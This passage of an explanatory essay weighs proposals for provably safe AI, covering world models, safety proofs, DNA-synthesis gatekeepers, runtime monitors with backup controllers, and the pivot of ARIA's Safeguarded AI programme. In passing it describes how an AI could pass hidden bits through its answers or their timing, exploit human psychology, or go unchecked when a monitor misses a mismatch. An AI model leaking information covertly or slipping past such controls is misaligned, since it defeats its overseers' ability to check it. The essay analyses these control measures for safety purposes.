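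It is also unclear how anyone would know that the model is sound. Loose bounds are harmless only if they are correct, and if the model leaves out a danger, a policy can have a valid safety proof and still cause a disaster. Critics point to NASA's Perseverance lander. Engineers proved properties of its software but had no proof that it would land safely on Mars.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI can only carry out complicated, dangerous plans if the world is predictable enough, in which case it should be possible to model it well. The first point is right, but it is a reason to write assumptions down and doesn't justify calling the result a guarantee. The second is weaker because an AI may only need to predict the consequences of one plan, while a verifier's model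 has to cover every plan the verifier might approve, in a form that people can check.

The two sides have also argued about a machine that makes DNA. Critics say that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann proposes a simpler test, checking whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell by modelling how each interacts with every protein on the cell's surface. The test would also block some useful gene therapies, as a cautious model is expected to do. But it covers only one kind of harm, and a sequence that codes for a poison could do damage in another way. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggests that a biosafety board keep a list of approved sequences, with engineers guaranteeing only that the machine makes nothing else. That seems far more achievable, but it leaves the biological judgement to the board.

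Human psychology is even harder. A commenter asked Ammann how anyone could build a sound model of it, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. One possible defence, in Ammann's reply to critics, is to accept an answer only if it comes with a proof that it is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or refuse, so it can pass on at most one bit of hidden information. Another commenter proposed assuming that people are safe below some total number of bits, but acknowledged that nobody knows the number and that the timing of answers could leak more.

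Ammann also wants a monitor to compare events with the model while the AI's controller runs, and a simpler backup controller to take over if they don't match. In one design, the verifier only has to show, over at least the next two steps, that the backup could still bring the system to safety. Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring but says it would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. That goes too far, because a guarantee that depends on a model is worth monitoring. With this setup, safety also depends on the monitor noticing a mismatch in time and on the backup coping with a situation that the model got wrong.

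Much of the disagreement is about scope. Ammann accepts that the approach suits chatbots poorly, as it does any setting where the choices of individual people matter, and recommends it for well-understood areas such as power grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that they are necessary.

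The evidence favours Ammann's view in closed domains, where model checkers already compute sound bounds. Nobody has yet demonstrated a sound and useful bound for an AI acting in the open world.

Results on small models also suggest that loose bounds would be common. Vinzent and colleagues knew their environments exactly, yet their lowest upper bound on the probability of unsafe behaviour was 0.19. König and colleagues couldn't prove any of six excellent pole-balancing policies safe for 200 steps. A gatekeeper might do better because it checks proposed actions rather than analysing a network, but uncertainty about the environment would loosen its bounds further.

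Withholding approval also works only if operators accept the gatekeeper's decision. The British research agency ARIA funds the Safeguarded AI programme, which originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

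The change began in 2025, when the programme dropped a plan to fund specialised AI systems because general ones were improving quickly. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a first demonstration. Neither document says that the world is too complex to model, and the programme still aims to model physical systems with neural network controllers. It runs until the end of 2027. A firewall handles digital messages in formats that people designed, so a success there would be valuable for security but would be little evidence that anyone can model the open world.
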